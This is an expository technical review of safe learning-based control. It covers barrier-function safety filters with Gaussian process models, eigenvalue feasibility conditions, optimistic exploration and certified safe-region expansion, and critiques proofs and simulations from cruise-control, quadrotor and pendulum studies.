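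A controller needs data to stay safe when it does not know what its own actions do. Suppose the cart's velocity is 0.5 + gu, where g is either 1 or −1 depending on how the motor was wired, which nobody recorded. The margin is 0.5 in both cases, so a safe command exists at the wall. That command is u = −1 if g is 1, and u = 1 if g is −1. The wrong one drives the cart into the wall at 1.5. The margin assumption does not determine the sign of g, so the cart has to try a command while it is still far enough from the wall to do so safely.

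Uncertainty similar to that from reversed wiring also arises in machines with several actuators. For example, an error in a robot arm's modeled inertia changes the predicted effect of each joint's torque on the motion, so the combination of torques that moves the arm away from an obstacle may be uncertain.

### The matrix condition

Castañeda and colleagues worked out when the filter has a solution if the action's effect is uncertain. Their Gaussian process learns a correction to dh/dt directly, so its error bound is in the same units as dh/dt. Let b̂ be the predicted value of b and Σ the matrix of the model's uncertainty about b. Suppose the action gets stronger in a fixed direction e, such as a particular mix of braking and steering.

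Each extra unit of action changes the predicted dh/dt by b̂·e. It also widens the confidence bound, eventually by β√(eᵀΣe) per unit. If the predicted effect is the larger of the two, a strong enough action, with the right sign, must pass the filter, whatever the drift. Squaring both quantities and subtracting gives eᵀFe, where

F = β²Σ − b̂b̂ᵀ.

The smallest eigenvalue of F, written λ† in the papers, is the minimum of eᵀFe over all unit vectors e. If λ† is negative, the known effect of the action outweighs the uncertainty about that effect in at least one direction, and the filter has a solution. The corresponding eigenvector gives a direction for the backup action. A computer can check the sign of λ† before it tries to solve the filter.

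With a single brake, F is the squared half-width of the confidence interval for the brake's effect minus the square of the estimated effect. It is negative exactly when the interval excludes zero and so establishes whether braking raises or lowers h. Full reverse was safe for the cart because the same information was available. *Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* (2024) derives a similar requirement, that the error in the learned effect of the action must not dominate its nominal effect.

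When a system has several actuators, one well-understood actuator can be enough to guarantee a safe action. For example, a car may have used engine braking often but never its wheel brakes. Each unit of wheel braking has an estimated effect on dh/dt of 1, with a half-width of 1.5, so it might have no effect or even the opposite effect. Each unit of engine braking has an estimated effect of 0.2, with a half-width of 0.1. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the smallest eigenvalue is about −0.06, and its eigenvector consists mostly of engine braking. The filter can rely on engine braking because each unit is sure to contribute at least 0.1, although it may need many units.

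A negative eigenvalue is sufficient but not necessary. The 2021 paper gives the complete condition, which has a geometric interpretation. Plotted against the action, the uncertainty term is a bowl whose sides straighten into a cone, and the rest of the filter's condition is a plane. The permitted actions are those where the plane lies on or above the bowl. If the plane is steeper than the cone in some direction, it eventually rises above the bowl, and arbitrarily strong actions in that direction pass. If it is less steep in every direction, it either cuts off a bounded, elliptical set of actions or misses the bowl entirely. (When the slopes are equal, the boundary of the set is a parabola.)

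The filter can therefore have solutions when the eigenvalue is positive, but Castañeda and colleagues later came to regard this situation as undesirable, describing it as one where the filter depends on the system being safe with little or no action. For example, a car far from the vehicle ahead can satisfy the barrier condition while coasting. If the car later has to brake and the effect of braking is still unknown, the filter will have no solution.

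### Why ordinary driving does not reveal the brakes

A controller that collects data while doing its job may never learn the effect that matters most. If the cart with the unknown wiring only coasts with u = 0, 10,000 readings from the poorer sensor determine the drift to within about 0.02, but every reading is equally consistent with g = 1 and g = −1. The model looks accurate because it predicts coasting well, but it contains no information about how to avoid the wall.

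Cruise control has the same difficulty. If the car accelerates towards its set speed on a clear road at a single throttle setting, the controller can estimate the combined effect of engine force and rolling resistance, but not how much each contributes. The uncertainty about braking stays high, and the problem appears only when the car approaches another vehicle and the barrier condition begins to restrict it.

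In 2022, Castañeda and colleagues proposed monitoring the eigenvalue at all times, even when the car is in no danger. The filter runs as usual while the eigenvalue stays below a threshold set just under zero. When the eigenvalue reaches that threshold, the controller interrupts the task, applies an action along the backup direction and adds the resulting measurement to its data. The car therefore brakes briefly while the data are still sufficient to prove that braking is safe. These measurements focus on the one direction that safety requires, so the car does not have to try every combination of actions. The algorithm also takes routine measurements at regular intervals to improve performance.

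One measurement can make a large difference because a stronger action gives a clearer signal. If the sensor's error in dh/dt is about 1, an action of size 1 reveals the effect per unit to within about 1, and an action of size 10 reveals it to within about 0.1. The proof therefore uses an action strong enough to bring the uncertainty in the backup direction so close to zero that the eigenvalue becomes negative again.

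### The cruise-control simulations

Both studies simulated a car with a target speed of 24 m/s following another moving at a constant 14 m/s, and both used the barrier z − 1.8v. In the 2021 simulation, the car's true mass (3,300 kg) and rolling resistance were twice their values in the nominal model. A filter that used the nominal model let the car leave the safe set after about seven seconds.

Castañeda and colleagues then trained a Gaussian process over seven episodes. In the first, the car used the nominal filter until it violated the safety condition. In each later episode, it used the robust filter and stopped when no action passed. After each episode, they added the new data to the model for the next one. By the last episode, with 189 data points, the filter found an action that passed throughout, and the car performed almost as well as one whose controller knew the true dynamics. Computing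 each action took about 7 milliseconds on a laptop.

The robust filter became infeasible before any violation in every episode where it was used, which is evidence that it fails early enough to serve as a warning. But the researchers could respond by ending the simulation, whereas a car on a road would still be moving. The first data also came from a run that ended in a violation, so the experiment is better evidence that a system can learn to be safe than that it can stay safe while learning.

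The 2022 simulation addresses both weaknesses. The car starts with no data, travelling at 20 m/s and 100 metres behind the other vehicle, and must finish in a single run.

| Controller | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Nominal model, no learning | Left the safe set |
| Robust filter with routine measurements only | Ran out of permitted actions and left the safe set |
| The same with triggered braking measurements | Stayed safe, braking from time to time |
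| The full algorithm with informative earlier data | Stayed safe without any triggered braking |

The comparison between the second and third rows is the most informative. Both controllers used the same filter and collected data throughout, but only the one that deliberately tested its brakes still had a permitted action when it reached the slower car. Testing them meant occasionally braking on a clear road, which Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge harms performance.

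The example is less convincing evidence that such data are necessary. A car has one wheel force, and its designer knows that a negative force slows it down, whatever its mass. With a valid barrier and a known brake limit, full braking would have been safe without any measurements. The second controller failed because its Gaussian process did not include this knowledge. The method is more useful for a machine with several actuators, or one whose actions have different effects in different states.

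### How far the theorem reaches

The main theorem of the 2022 work is that the safe set is forward invariant with probability at least 1 − δ. The central step is *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if the filter has a solution now, the algorithm ensures it will still have one later. The result has two important limits.

The eigenvalue condition guarantees that some multiple of the backup direction passes the filter, but it places no cap on the action, so that multiple may be more than the machine can deliver. For the cart with an estimated drift of 0.6, an estimated motor effect of 1 and a half-width of 0.8√(1 + u²), the eigenvalue is 0.64 − 1 = −0.36, so the condition holds. But at the wall the filter requires a command of about −3.6, and the cart can deliver only −1. With that limit, the filter has a solution only when the cart is at least 0.73 from the wall.

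The proof also relies on strong actions to make measurements informative, so a cap weakens both parts of the argument. A machine with weak actuators would have to repeat its measurements and average them. The need for strong actions also conflicts with the theorem's confidence bound, which applies only to actions within a bounded set and uses a β that depends on the size of that set. This can probably be fixed, since the information gain in β grows only logarithmically with the permitted action strength, but the designer would have to set the limit before the run and could not raise it as needed.

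For the margin threshold, Capone and colleagues assume a bounded set of actions and a positive margin within it, so a half-width below ε/4 guarantees a safe action that the machine can perform. The eigenvalue condition doesn't require a value for the margin, but it assumes unlimited force. Real machines have limited force, so a designer would want to check the filter directly at the strongest available actions.

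Two further assumptions are that the predicted effect b̂ is never zero along the trajectory, and that after each triggered measurement the newly predicted effect is still nonzero along the previous backup direction. A designer cannot verify either before switching the machine on, because both depend on where the machine goes and what its sensors measure.

Castañeda and colleagues regard these assumptions as consistent with the confidence bound, with good reason. If the eigenvalue is negative and the bound holds, the true effect along the backup direction cannot be zero, so a sufficiently accurate measurement should not make the prediction zero either. But an accurate measurement again requires a strong action. The first assumption also overlaps with the conclusion, since a negative eigenvalue already implies that b̂ is not zero.

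The theorem requires a negative eigenvalue at the start too, when the controller may have no data. The controller must therefore have a nominal model good enough to identify one safe direction, which the cart with the unknown wiring lacks.

Finally, the proof assumes that each triggered measurement is instantaneous. The eigenvalue changes continuously as the state moves, so it must reach the threshold before it reaches zero, and the controller receives the new data at that moment. In the 2021 simulation, the controller estimated dh/dt from the change in h over a sampling interval, as a real one might. During that interval, the eigenvalue can pass the threshold and become positive, and the car can travel some distance before the controller has data on the effect of braking.

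## Learning fast enough to recover before the boundary

The triggered braking of Castañeda and colleagues works only while at least one action is provably safe under the model. The cart with the unknown wiring starts with no such action, and most methods would rely on a backup controller to protect it. Capone and colleagues use no backup controller. When no action passes their filter, the system tries the action that looks most promising, measures the result and updates its model. They prove that a system that samples fast enough will find a safe action before it reaches the boundary. This exploration is meant to get the filter working again, not to enlarge the region the system may use.

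*Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. In both versions, the Gaussian process can start by predicting zero everywhere, but the designer must supply a valid barrier with a positive margin ε, a limit V on how fast the state can change, and a bound B on the norm of the dynamics.

### The algorithm

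The robust filter uses the lower confidence bound on dh/dt, which subtracts the uncertainty from the prediction. The upper confidence bound adds it instead,

∇h · μ_N(x, u) + L_h β_N σ_N(x, u),

and gives the highest dh/dt that the model considers possible. The algorithm of Capone and colleagues uses both.

1. While some action has a lower bound above −α(h) + ε/2, apply the filter as usual.
2. When the best lower bound falls to −α(h) + ε/2, find the action with the highest upper bound.
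3. Apply that action for a fixed interval Δt and take one noisy measurement of dx/dt, at the state where the interval began.
4. Add the measurement to the data, update the model and return to step 1.

The action with the highest upper bound may turn out to be the worst one available, but trying it can provide information that a cautious action does not. The cart's velocity toward the wall is 0.5 + bu, where b is either 1 or −1. Coasting has the highest lower bound, because the cart then approaches the wall at exactly 0.5, while a full command in either direction might make it approach at 1.5. But coasting provides no information about b, so a cart that always chose the cautious action would coast into the wall. A full command either moves the cart away from the wall or produces evidence that the opposite command will.

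The optimistic choice requires a different kind of computation from the filter because it maximizes the upper bound, which is a convex function of the action. The maximum lies at an extreme of the permitted range, and a solver that climbs from one starting point can stop at the wrong extreme. If each component of the action has its own limits, the controller can instead check every corner of the range. There are two corners for the cart and sixteen for a quadrotor with four inputs.

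### Why the failures run out

Suppose the confidence bound holds and the filter has just failed. By the margin assumption, the best action on the true system achieves a dh/dt of at least −α(h) + ε. The chosen action has the highest upper bound, so its upper bound is also at least −α(h) + ε. Its lower bound is at most −α(h) + ε/2, because otherwise it would have passed the filter. The two bounds therefore differ by at least ε/2, so the half-width at the chosen action is at least ε/4.

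Every exploratory measurement is therefore taken where the model is still substantially uncertain. The number of such measurements is limited, because each one provides a substantial amount of information and the total cannot exceed the information gain γ_N.

To turn this into a number, consider a measurement at an input where the model's standard deviation is σ. It reveals ½ log(1 + σ²/σ_noise²), and these amounts add up to at most γ_N. If the prior variance is never more than 1, the concavity of the logarithm gives

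σ² ≤ log(1 + σ²/σ_noise²) / log(1 + 1/σ_noise²).

Adding this up over N measurements shows that the variances just before each measurement sum to at most 2γ_N / log(1 + 1/σ_noise²). For a single unknown number with prior variance 1 and noise variance 1, the variance before the nth measurement is 1/n. Over 100 measurements, these variances sum to 5.2, below the bound of 6.7.

The half-width is L_h β_N σ, and at each of the N failures it was at least ε/4. Squaring and adding gives

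N ≤ 32 L_h² β_N² γ_N / (ε² log(1 + 1/σ_noise²)).

If the state has several components, γ_N here is the sum of their information gains. Let N_max be a number too large to satisfy this inequality. The filter then fails fewer than N_max times, however long the run lasts.

Such a number exists if γ_N grows more slowly than √N, which is also the condition for the bound to tighten. The action adds little to γ_N, because the dynamics are linear in the action and each of its components adds only one more function of the state and a logarithmic term. Whether the condition holds therefore depends mainly on the kernel and the number of state variables.

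The number of failures is limited even though, as shown earlier, the cart learns almost nothing about a drift that varies along the track by measuring at one place. Repeated measurements at one place soon bring the half-width there below ε/4, and the filter then stops failing there. Failures elsewhere count towards the same total, so N_max has to cover every place in the safe set where the filter could fail, and it can be very large.

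One step in the preprint of the 2025 paper needs a correction. To show that the filter eventually works everywhere, the proof supposes that it still fails at some state and picks the action with the highest lower bound there, but the next line uses a property of the action with the highest upper bound. The coasting cart is a counterexample to this step. Coasting has the highest lower bound, but it has no uncertainty, so its half-width is zero and the step needs at least ε/4. Picking the action with the highest upper bound repairs the proof and leaves the count unchanged.

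A more serious flaw in the 2023 proof is that it adds up the half-widths but applies a bound that holds for the sum of their squares. Half-widths below 1 are larger than their squares, so the resulting count is too low and grows too slowly as ε shrinks. Averaging out noise to reach an accuracy proportional to ε takes a number of measurements proportional to 1/ε², as in the 2025 formula.

### Why the boundary is far enough away

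A limit on the number of failures is useful only if the system is still in the safe set after the last one. The filter's reserve of ε/2 leaves room for these failures. Once α(h) has fallen to ε/2, any action that passes the filter gives dh/dt ≥ 0, so h cannot fall while the filter is working. From there, only exploratory intervals can carry the system to the boundary.

Since h falls by at most L_h V Δt in one interval, α(h) falls by at most L_α L_h V Δt, where L_α is again the steepest slope of α. To use up the remaining ε/2, the system needs at least ε/(2 L_α L_h V Δt) exploratory intervals, and each of them begins with a failure of the filter. If that number is greater than N_max, the system cannot get to the boundary. This gives the condition on the sampling interval:

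Δt < ε / (2 L_α L_h V N_max).

With probability at least 1 − δ, a system that samples this fast and starts with α(h) of at least ε never leaves the safe set.

The preprint reverses the inequality in its statement of the theorem and omits the factor of 2, requiring Δt to be *greater* than ε/(L_α L_h V N_max). That condition would allow a cart to sample just once an hour. This is almost certainly a slip, because the proof uses the condition given above and the discussion recommends sampling more often. A likely cause is that the paper sometimes calls Δt a sampling frequency, which should be high.

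The 2023 algorithm rightly samples more often when the system is closer to the boundary. When the filter fails, it sets the time between measurements by dividing the current value of h by the fastest rate at which h could fall, and then by the number of measurements it needs. Capone and colleagues also suggest triggering measurements by distance: divide the range of h into one segment per measurement, and sample whenever the system enters a new segment. Sampling would then stop if the system stopped approaching the boundary.

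The sampling interval Δt has to shrink at least as fast as the cube of the margin ε, because N_max grows at least as fast as 1/ε² and the distance available for exploring shrinks in proportion to ε. Halving the margin therefore means sampling at least eight times as often.

### A brake of unknown sign

In the example of the cart with the unknown wiring, distance is in metres and time is in seconds. The designer knows that the drift is 0.5 and that b is either 1 or −1. The velocity sensor has errors of standard deviation 1, and α(h) = h. A filter without the reserve lets the cart coast until it is 0.5 metres from the wall. At that point no action passes the filter, and the controller still has to learn which way the motor works.

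At a full command in either direction, a reading minus the drift, multiplied by the command, equals b plus noise. With 95 per cent confidence at all times, the average of n such values is within

√(2 log(π²n²/0.15) / n)

of b, by the same splitting of the failure probability as before. Since the two possible values of b are 2 apart, the sign is settled once this half-width drops below 1. It is 1.009 after 20 readings and 0.989 after 21.

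In the worst case b is 1 and the cart holds u = 1 throughout, heading for the wall at 1.5 m/s, so it covers the half metre in a third of a second. To fit 21 readings into that time, it must take one about every 16 milliseconds, or 63 a second, which ordinary control hardware can manage. With the reserve, exploration would begin 0.75 metres from the wall, and a reading every 24 milliseconds would be enough. A cart that tested its motor 5 metres from the wall would have 159 milliseconds for each reading. Capone and colleagues mention exploring before the filter fails as a possible improvement, and for this cart it would relax the timing more than any other change.

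The algorithm would rarely come close to the worst case, because it reverses the command whenever the estimate of b changes sign, rather than holding u = 1. If the sensor errors are normal, the estimate has the wrong sign 16 per cent of the time after one reading and about 1 per cent of the time after five. If the initial guess is wrong, the cart goes the wrong way for an average of 1.3 intervals before the sign is settled. At 16 milliseconds an interval, that is about 3 centimetres.

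The count of 21 depends on knowing that b has only two possible values. If b could be any number, the controller would need a half-width of ε/4 = 0.125 to be certain that an action passes the filter with the reserve, which takes the 2,544 readings calculated earlier. The general formula for N_max, with B = 1, gives about ten times that number.

| Basis of the count | Readings | Longest interval, starting 0.5 m away |
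|---|---|---|
| b is 1 or −1 | 21 | 16 ms |
| b is any number, direct interval | 2,544 | 0.13 ms |
| b is any number, general formula | About 26,000 | 0.013 ms |

The theorem's condition is twice as strict as the last row, at 0.0064 milliseconds, because it counts only the final 0.25 metres. If the drift were 0.75, which halves the margin, the general formula would require about 129,000 readings. The formula has to cover every function the kernel allows, and most of that protection is unnecessary when only one number is unknown. A designer who can list the few ways a machine might be miswired or misconfigured would do much better using that list than relying on the theorem.

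### The simulations

Both papers report the same two simulations, with measurements taken every 10⁻⁵ seconds. One is the cruise-control problem, with a 1,650-kilogram car and a controller that had no prior model of it. At first the filter often failed to find a safe action, and each batch of exploratory measurements raised the lower bound sharply. After about 6 seconds the filter no longer needed further exploration, and h stayed positive for the whole 100 seconds.

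The other simulation was of a quadrotor whose thrust changes near the ground. The controller was given that velocity is the rate of change of position, but not how the motors affected the quadrotor's motion. It had to satisfy two barriers, one for altitude and one that kept the quadrotor within a fixed distance of a central point. The filter recovered after about 2 seconds, and the quadrotor then hovered for the rest of the 50-second run.

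These runs show that optimistic exploration can work from a very poor starting model, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem. The 2023 paper states that the theoretical number of measurements can be very conservative, and its sampling interval of 10⁻⁵ seconds is short but was not calculated from the formula. The quadrotor's exploration also alternated between two barriers, whereas the theorem covers only one. The proof does not rule out an action that looks best for altitude but pushes the quadrotor out of its permitted region.

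The claim that the algorithm starts without data also needs qualifying, because each simulation began with ten data points, used only to tune the kernel's settings. A real machine would have to collect even these few points safely before the algorithm began. The stated probability also does not account for the chance that they produced the wrong settings.

Capone and colleagues also compared their method with random exploration, which picks any permitted action with equal probability whenever the filter fails. They ran 100 simulations from random starting states in the safe set and repeated the comparison at several sampling rates. Both methods failed in some runs when the rate was low. Optimistic exploration failed less often and needed less data. This is the most useful experiment for judging the algorithm, because it isolates the choice of exploratory action and includes sampling rates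 at which the method fails. However, random exploration is a weaker baseline than a controller that tests its brakes early, as in the cruise-control simulation of Castañeda and colleagues, would have been.

### Sampling faster has limits

The theorem's proof still works if the noise is larger, the margin smaller or the machine faster, as long as the sampling interval is short enough. This assumes that the noise in each measurement of dx/dt is independent of the noise in the others and stays the same size at any sampling rate.

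Real sensor errors persist for a while. If the cart's velocity sensor had errors lasting about a millisecond, the controller could get only about 330 effectively independent readings in a third of a second, however often it sampled. That is plenty to determine the sign of b, but far short of the 2,544 readings needed in the middle row of the table.

An accelerometer measures a rate of change directly, but many machines rely on a camera or laser rangefinder, which measures position. The controller then has to estimate velocity by dividing the difference between two positions by the time between them, Δt. If the position errors are 1 millimetre, the velocity error is about 0.09 m/s with readings 16 milliseconds apart and about 140 m/s with readings 10⁻⁵ seconds apart. If the controller treats each difference as a separate velocity measurement, the number of measurements it needs grows as 1/Δt²,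 so the total learning time increases as the interval shrinks. Fitting a curve through many positions avoids this, but the errors in the fitted velocities are then correlated, and the proof does not cover correlated errors.

Computation also takes time. Castañeda and colleagues reported 7 milliseconds per action, which is 700 times the interval in these simulations. Six seconds contain 600,000 intervals, and if the controller had explored in all of them, the table of kernel similarities would have had 360 billion entries. The simulated car explored only part of the time, but a real controller at this rate would need an approximate Gaussian process, and the bound would have to include the approximation's errors. Capone and colleagues advise making model updates as fast as possible when the sampling rate is limited.

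Delayed readings let the cart move closer to the boundary before any learning happens. If each reading reached the controller a tenth of a second late, the 21 readings would have to fit into the remaining 0.23 seconds, and the longest interval between them would drop from 16 to 11 milliseconds. Motors also respond slowly. If the cart's motor takes 50 milliseconds to respond and the controller reverses the command every 16, the measured velocity reflects earlier commands, and the model matches it to the wrong command. To avoid this, the designer would have to treat the motor's output as another state variable, which increases both the relative degree of the barrier and the number of inputs to the kernel.

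Capone and colleagues expect the machine to tolerate exploratory actions because these are the safest actions under an optimistic reading of the data. This is reasonable with respect to the barrier, but the barrier measures distance from danger, not wear. The highest upper bound lies at an extreme of the command range, so the algorithm explores at full strength and may reverse the command from one interval to the next.

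### Stronger and weaker actions

The theorem accounts for the machine's limits through the margin, which depends on the strongest available action, and through the speed limit V. The quadrotor simulation was not a demanding test of either. It allowed thrust accelerations of up to about 1,500 times gravity (15,000, with gravity at 9.81), so it provides little evidence about a machine that can barely lift its own weight.

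Capone and colleagues suggest that a designer could restrict the permitted actions to reduce V and so allow slower sampling. For the cart, however, the restriction requires faster sampling. Limiting the command to 0.75 in either direction reduces the worst speed from 1.5 to 1.25 m/s, so the cart has 0.4 seconds instead of 0.33. But a weaker command gives a weaker signal, so determining the sign of b takes 42 readings instead of 21, and the longest allowable sampling interval falls from 16 to 9.5 milliseconds. The restriction also halves the margin, from 0.5 to 0.25. Restricting actions would help only if the excluded actions added speed without adding information or braking power, as with a steering command that has no effect on the distance to the wall.

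The 2023 paper argues that the margin is easy to obtain. If the barrier condition holds with α(h) = ah, including at states somewhat outside the safe set, then h + ε/a satisfies it with a margin of ε. The algebra is correct, but the new function describes a larger set, in which h can fall to −ε/a. Capone and colleagues say that the designer must therefore choose the original set so that leaving it by this amount is not catastrophic. For a cart facing a solid wall, the original boundary would have to be some distance in front of the wall, and the cart would have to be able to move back towards that boundary after crossing it.

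### Backup controllers remain the norm

Both papers name real machines as the next step, but as of October 2026 no hardware test of the algorithm appears to have been published. The closest experiments are in *Neural Barriers* (2026), which tests a different method on a physical robot whose controller learns the error in its dynamics model while avoiding obstacles. Compared with an earlier adaptive controller, it greatly reduced violations and brought the lowest value of h close to zero. The robot was more stable early in a run when its model had a warm start. In the trials reported in detail, the predicted error closely matched the measured error only from 35 seconds onwards. These timings are not directly comparable with the simulations, but they suggest that learning on a real robot may take much longer than the third of a second available to the cart.

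Other recent work keeps the backup controller that Capone and colleagues remove. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) switches between a learned policy and a linear backup policy. It assumes the designer already has the backup policy and a set of states that the policy keeps invariant. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) lets the safe set change as an estimator learns about the uncertain dynamics, but also builds that set around a backup controller. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) gives the usual reason for needing a backup controller: a system with limited actions can be inside the set h ≥ 0 and still have no action that meets the barrier condition.

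Capone and colleagues rule out that situation by assuming a positive margin. Engineers can test a specific backup controller before the machine runs, whereas a positive margin only implies that a good enough action exists. The backup controller is the easier assumption to justify for a machine that already has a reliable emergency stop. The bandit method is useful for a system with no such policy, such as a damaged aircraft whose controls now respond differently, provided its designers can still justify the barrier, margin and speed limit after the damage.

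## How far exploration inside the safe region can reach

The argument's last step is that data gathered under the filter tighten the error bound. Capone and colleagues need the bound to tighten only at states where the filter fails. Designers usually also want a robot that starts in a small region known to be safe to eventually be able to use most of the region that is actually safe.

The difficulty is circular because the agent may visit only states it can certify as safe, and it can certify a state only if its data constrain the dynamics there.

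If the dynamics are smooth, a measurement at one state also limits the dynamics nearby, which can show that a state is safe before the system visits it. Suppose the cart's drift changes by at most 2 per metre along the track. Full reverse moves the cart back wherever the drift is below 1, so the cart may advance to a position once it has shown that the drift stays below 1 all the way there. At the start it measures a drift of 0.5, with a half-width of 0.1. The drift is then at most 0.6 at the start and at most 1 anywhere in the next 0.2 metres. The cart moves to the edge of that stretch, measures the same drift and gains another 0.2 metres. Measuring at five places takes it to the wall, one metre away. If the drift could change by 20 per metre, the cart would need to measure at fifty places.

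The steps get shorter as the cart nears the limit of the safe region. Suppose the true drift rises steadily from 0.5 at the start to 1 at the halfway point, beyond which the cart could not return. With perfect measurements, each step covers half of the remaining distance, so the cart is half a millimetre short after ten steps and never quite arrives. With a confidence half-width of 0.1, it stops where the drift is 0.9, which is 10 centimetres short. Halving that shortfall takes about four times as many readings at each place. Theorems about safe exploration include a tolerance because the cart always stops short of the limit.

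Exploration can also stall completely. Suppose the drift is 0.5 everywhere except between 0.6 and 0.7 metres, where it rises to 1.2. The far side is safe, since the cart could hold its position there. But to reach it, the cart must enter a stretch that it can't back out of, without knowing whether the stretch ends before the wall. Measurements from the near side and a limit on the slope can never show that it does, because any valid upper bound on the drift must be at least 1.2 in the fast stretch and only grows with distance from the measurements. A designer who knew, for example, that the belt repeats the same pattern every 0.7 metres could build that into the model and might certify the far side without visiting it.

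### Growing a certified region

Berkenkamp and colleagues turned this kind of expansion into an algorithm for general systems in 2017. The designer supplies a Lyapunov function v and an initial policy that brings the system to rest from a small set of states, the safe seed. The algorithm converts the model's error bound into an interval for the value of v at the next step. It intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so an action that has passed the safety test at some state cannot fail it there later.

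For a region to be safe under a policy, v must fall at every state in it, but a computer can check only finitely many states. The algorithm checks a grid and requires a larger fall at each grid point, to cover the states in between. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, the upper end of the interval must be below

v(x) − τ(L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v),

where L_v, L_f and L_π are the steepest slopes of v, the dynamics and the policy. If all three are 1 and τ is 0.01, v must fall by more than 0.03. States within 0.03 of the resting point cannot pass, because v is already too small there to fall that far. The algorithm treats the seed as having passed, so near the resting point the guarantee is only as good as the designer's initial policy.

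The algorithm then looks for the policy that certifies the largest region. Within that region it may test any action that is certain to keep the system inside, even one that raises v, because the certified policy can bring the system back. Exploratory actions are therefore less restricted than the policy's own. The algorithm tests the permitted action with the widest interval.

The main theorem compares the algorithm with an idealised competitor. The competitor has the same seed and the same slope limits, and learns the next value of v to within ε wherever it may test. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never leaves the safe region, and after finitely many measurements it has certified everything that the competitor would. The sufficient number is the smallest n for which

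n/(β_n² γ_n) ≥ Cq(R + 1)/(L_v² ε²),

where q is the number of state variables, C depends on the noise and R is the number of state-action pairs that the competitor eventually certifies. A grid with 100 points for each of two state variables and one action has a million pairs, so R can be very large even for a simple machine.

The theorem shows that the algorithm makes good use of its seed, but not that the final region is large, because the competitor also generalises only through slope limits and stalls at the same gaps. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can bring the system to any state in the certified region that it selects for measurement. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes this as relying on a manual reset at every time step.

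The experiment used a practical version of the algorithm that gives up the exploration guarantee. A small neural network controlled a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque, and the designer's model had the same kinds of error as in the group's 2016 test. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown but still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen. This was an early demonstration that a policy could be learned while its safe region grew. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2, so the bound held at each state separately rather than at all states together, which makes the result weak evidence for the joint guarantee.

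### Travelling to the next measurement

A machine that runs without resets has to travel to the states it will measure, and its predicted position becomes less certain with every step. If, at each step, the model adds an error of at most 0.01 and the dynamics multiply existing error by at most L, then the total error after h steps is at most 0.01(1 + L + … + L^(h−1)).

| L | Error after 10 steps | Error after 30 steps |
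|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 1.6 |

A longer plan can take the system farther, but if L is above 1, the error soon grows too large for the plan to pass the safety check. A policy that corrects deviations along the way lowers L, which a fixed list of actions cannot do.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* dealt with this in 2018 by bounding whole predicted trajectories and making every plan end in a known safe set. The system carries out the first action of its plan, then plans again. If it finds no acceptable new plan, it follows the rest of the old one into the safe set, where a known controller keeps it safe. The test was again a simulated pendulum. The method ensures that the system can always return to the safe set, but not that it learns enough to go farther. Prajapat and colleagues see this as the general weakness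 of planning methods for unknown dynamics.

### Plans that teach something whatever happens

Prajapat and colleagues address this weakness for a machine that learns during a single uninterrupted run. Every plan must satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe set under every model within the error bound and every disturbance up to a known size. Under at least one of those models, it must also reach a state and action where the confidence interval is wider than a threshold ε_d.

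The model that predicts this informative visit may be wrong, so the system may never get there, but the attempt still provides information. Suppose the plan is for the cart to reach x = 0.6, where the drift is poorly known, and the plan is based on a drift of 0.5 on the way. If the true drift on the way is 0.3, the cart falls short. This can happen only because the estimate of the drift on the way was inaccurate, and the trip has now provided measurements there.

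To make this precise, suppose that the interval was narrower than a smaller threshold ε_c at every state the system actually visited. Let η be the largest disturbance, H the number of steps, L the steepest slope of the dynamics under the policy and L_w the steepest slope of the interval's width. The real and planned trajectories then differ by less than S(ε_c + η), where

S = 1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1).

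At any given step, the widths at the real and planned states therefore differ by less than L_w S(ε_c + η). If the plan's threshold is

ε_d = ε_c + L_w S(ε_c + η),

then the width at the real state must have been at least ε_c at the informative step, which contradicts the supposition. Every plan therefore produces at least one measurement where the interval is at least ε_c wide.

The information gain limits how many such measurements there can be, just as it limits the filter's failures in the method of Capone and colleagues. The number of plans is at most the largest n for which

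n/(β_n² γ_n) ≤ 8H/(ε_c² log(1 + H/σ_noise²)).

Exploration ends when no certified plan leads anywhere the dynamics are still uncertain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system has satisfied its constraints throughout. It can also certify every policy that is safe on the real machine with a tolerance ε to spare, if that policy is connected to one it has already certified, though it may first need to make a short move within the safe set.

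This result is much stronger than safety alone, because it guarantees that exploration will eventually reach what safe policies can reach. It also requires more than a single safe policy. Whichever model in the bound is true, a known policy must keep the system in the safe set. A controller must also be able to steer the system between any two states in that set in a limited number of steps, without leaving the set.

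A task may not require learning all of the dynamics. A second algorithm, SageDynX, compares the highest reward possible under any model in the bound with the reward it can guarantee. It stops exploring if the two are close; otherwise, it collects data useful for the task and replans from the system's current state. A certified route back to the safe set always exists, but the system rarely has to take it. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the final policy is within a constant times ε of the best connected policy. This result covers only finite-horizon rewards and assumes that the dynamics inside the safe set are already known to within ε_c.

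### How small the tolerance can be

The designer can make the tolerance ε as small as desired if there is no noise. With noise, the proof requires ε to be at least a constant times the largest disturbance, and that constant can be very large.

Prajapat and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose angle could range over 3.28 radians, with plans of 31 steps and disturbances of at most 0.001. If L = 0.9, L_w = 0.1 and the policy's slope is at most 1, their formulas require a tolerance of about 0.47 even if ε_c shrinks to zero. The exploration guarantee would then cover only policies that stay at least 0.47 radians inside both limits. If L is 1.1 instead, the smallest tolerance is about 800, so the guarantee covers nothing. For a fixed list of actions, as in the simulation, this pendulum's L is about 1.15 in the proof's norm.

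The figures show that a finite-time guarantee can be mathematically valid but vacuous for a particular machine. They do not show that the method performs badly, because the formulas assume that every error adds up in the worst direction, and a different way of measuring distance might reduce L. The safety guarantee does not depend on this tolerance.

### How many measurements any method needs

Prajapat and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the number of measurements needed. They treat a bandit problem as a one-step control problem. An algorithm that learned the dynamics with fewer measurements than these bounds could then solve the bandit problem faster than a known result about bandits allows.

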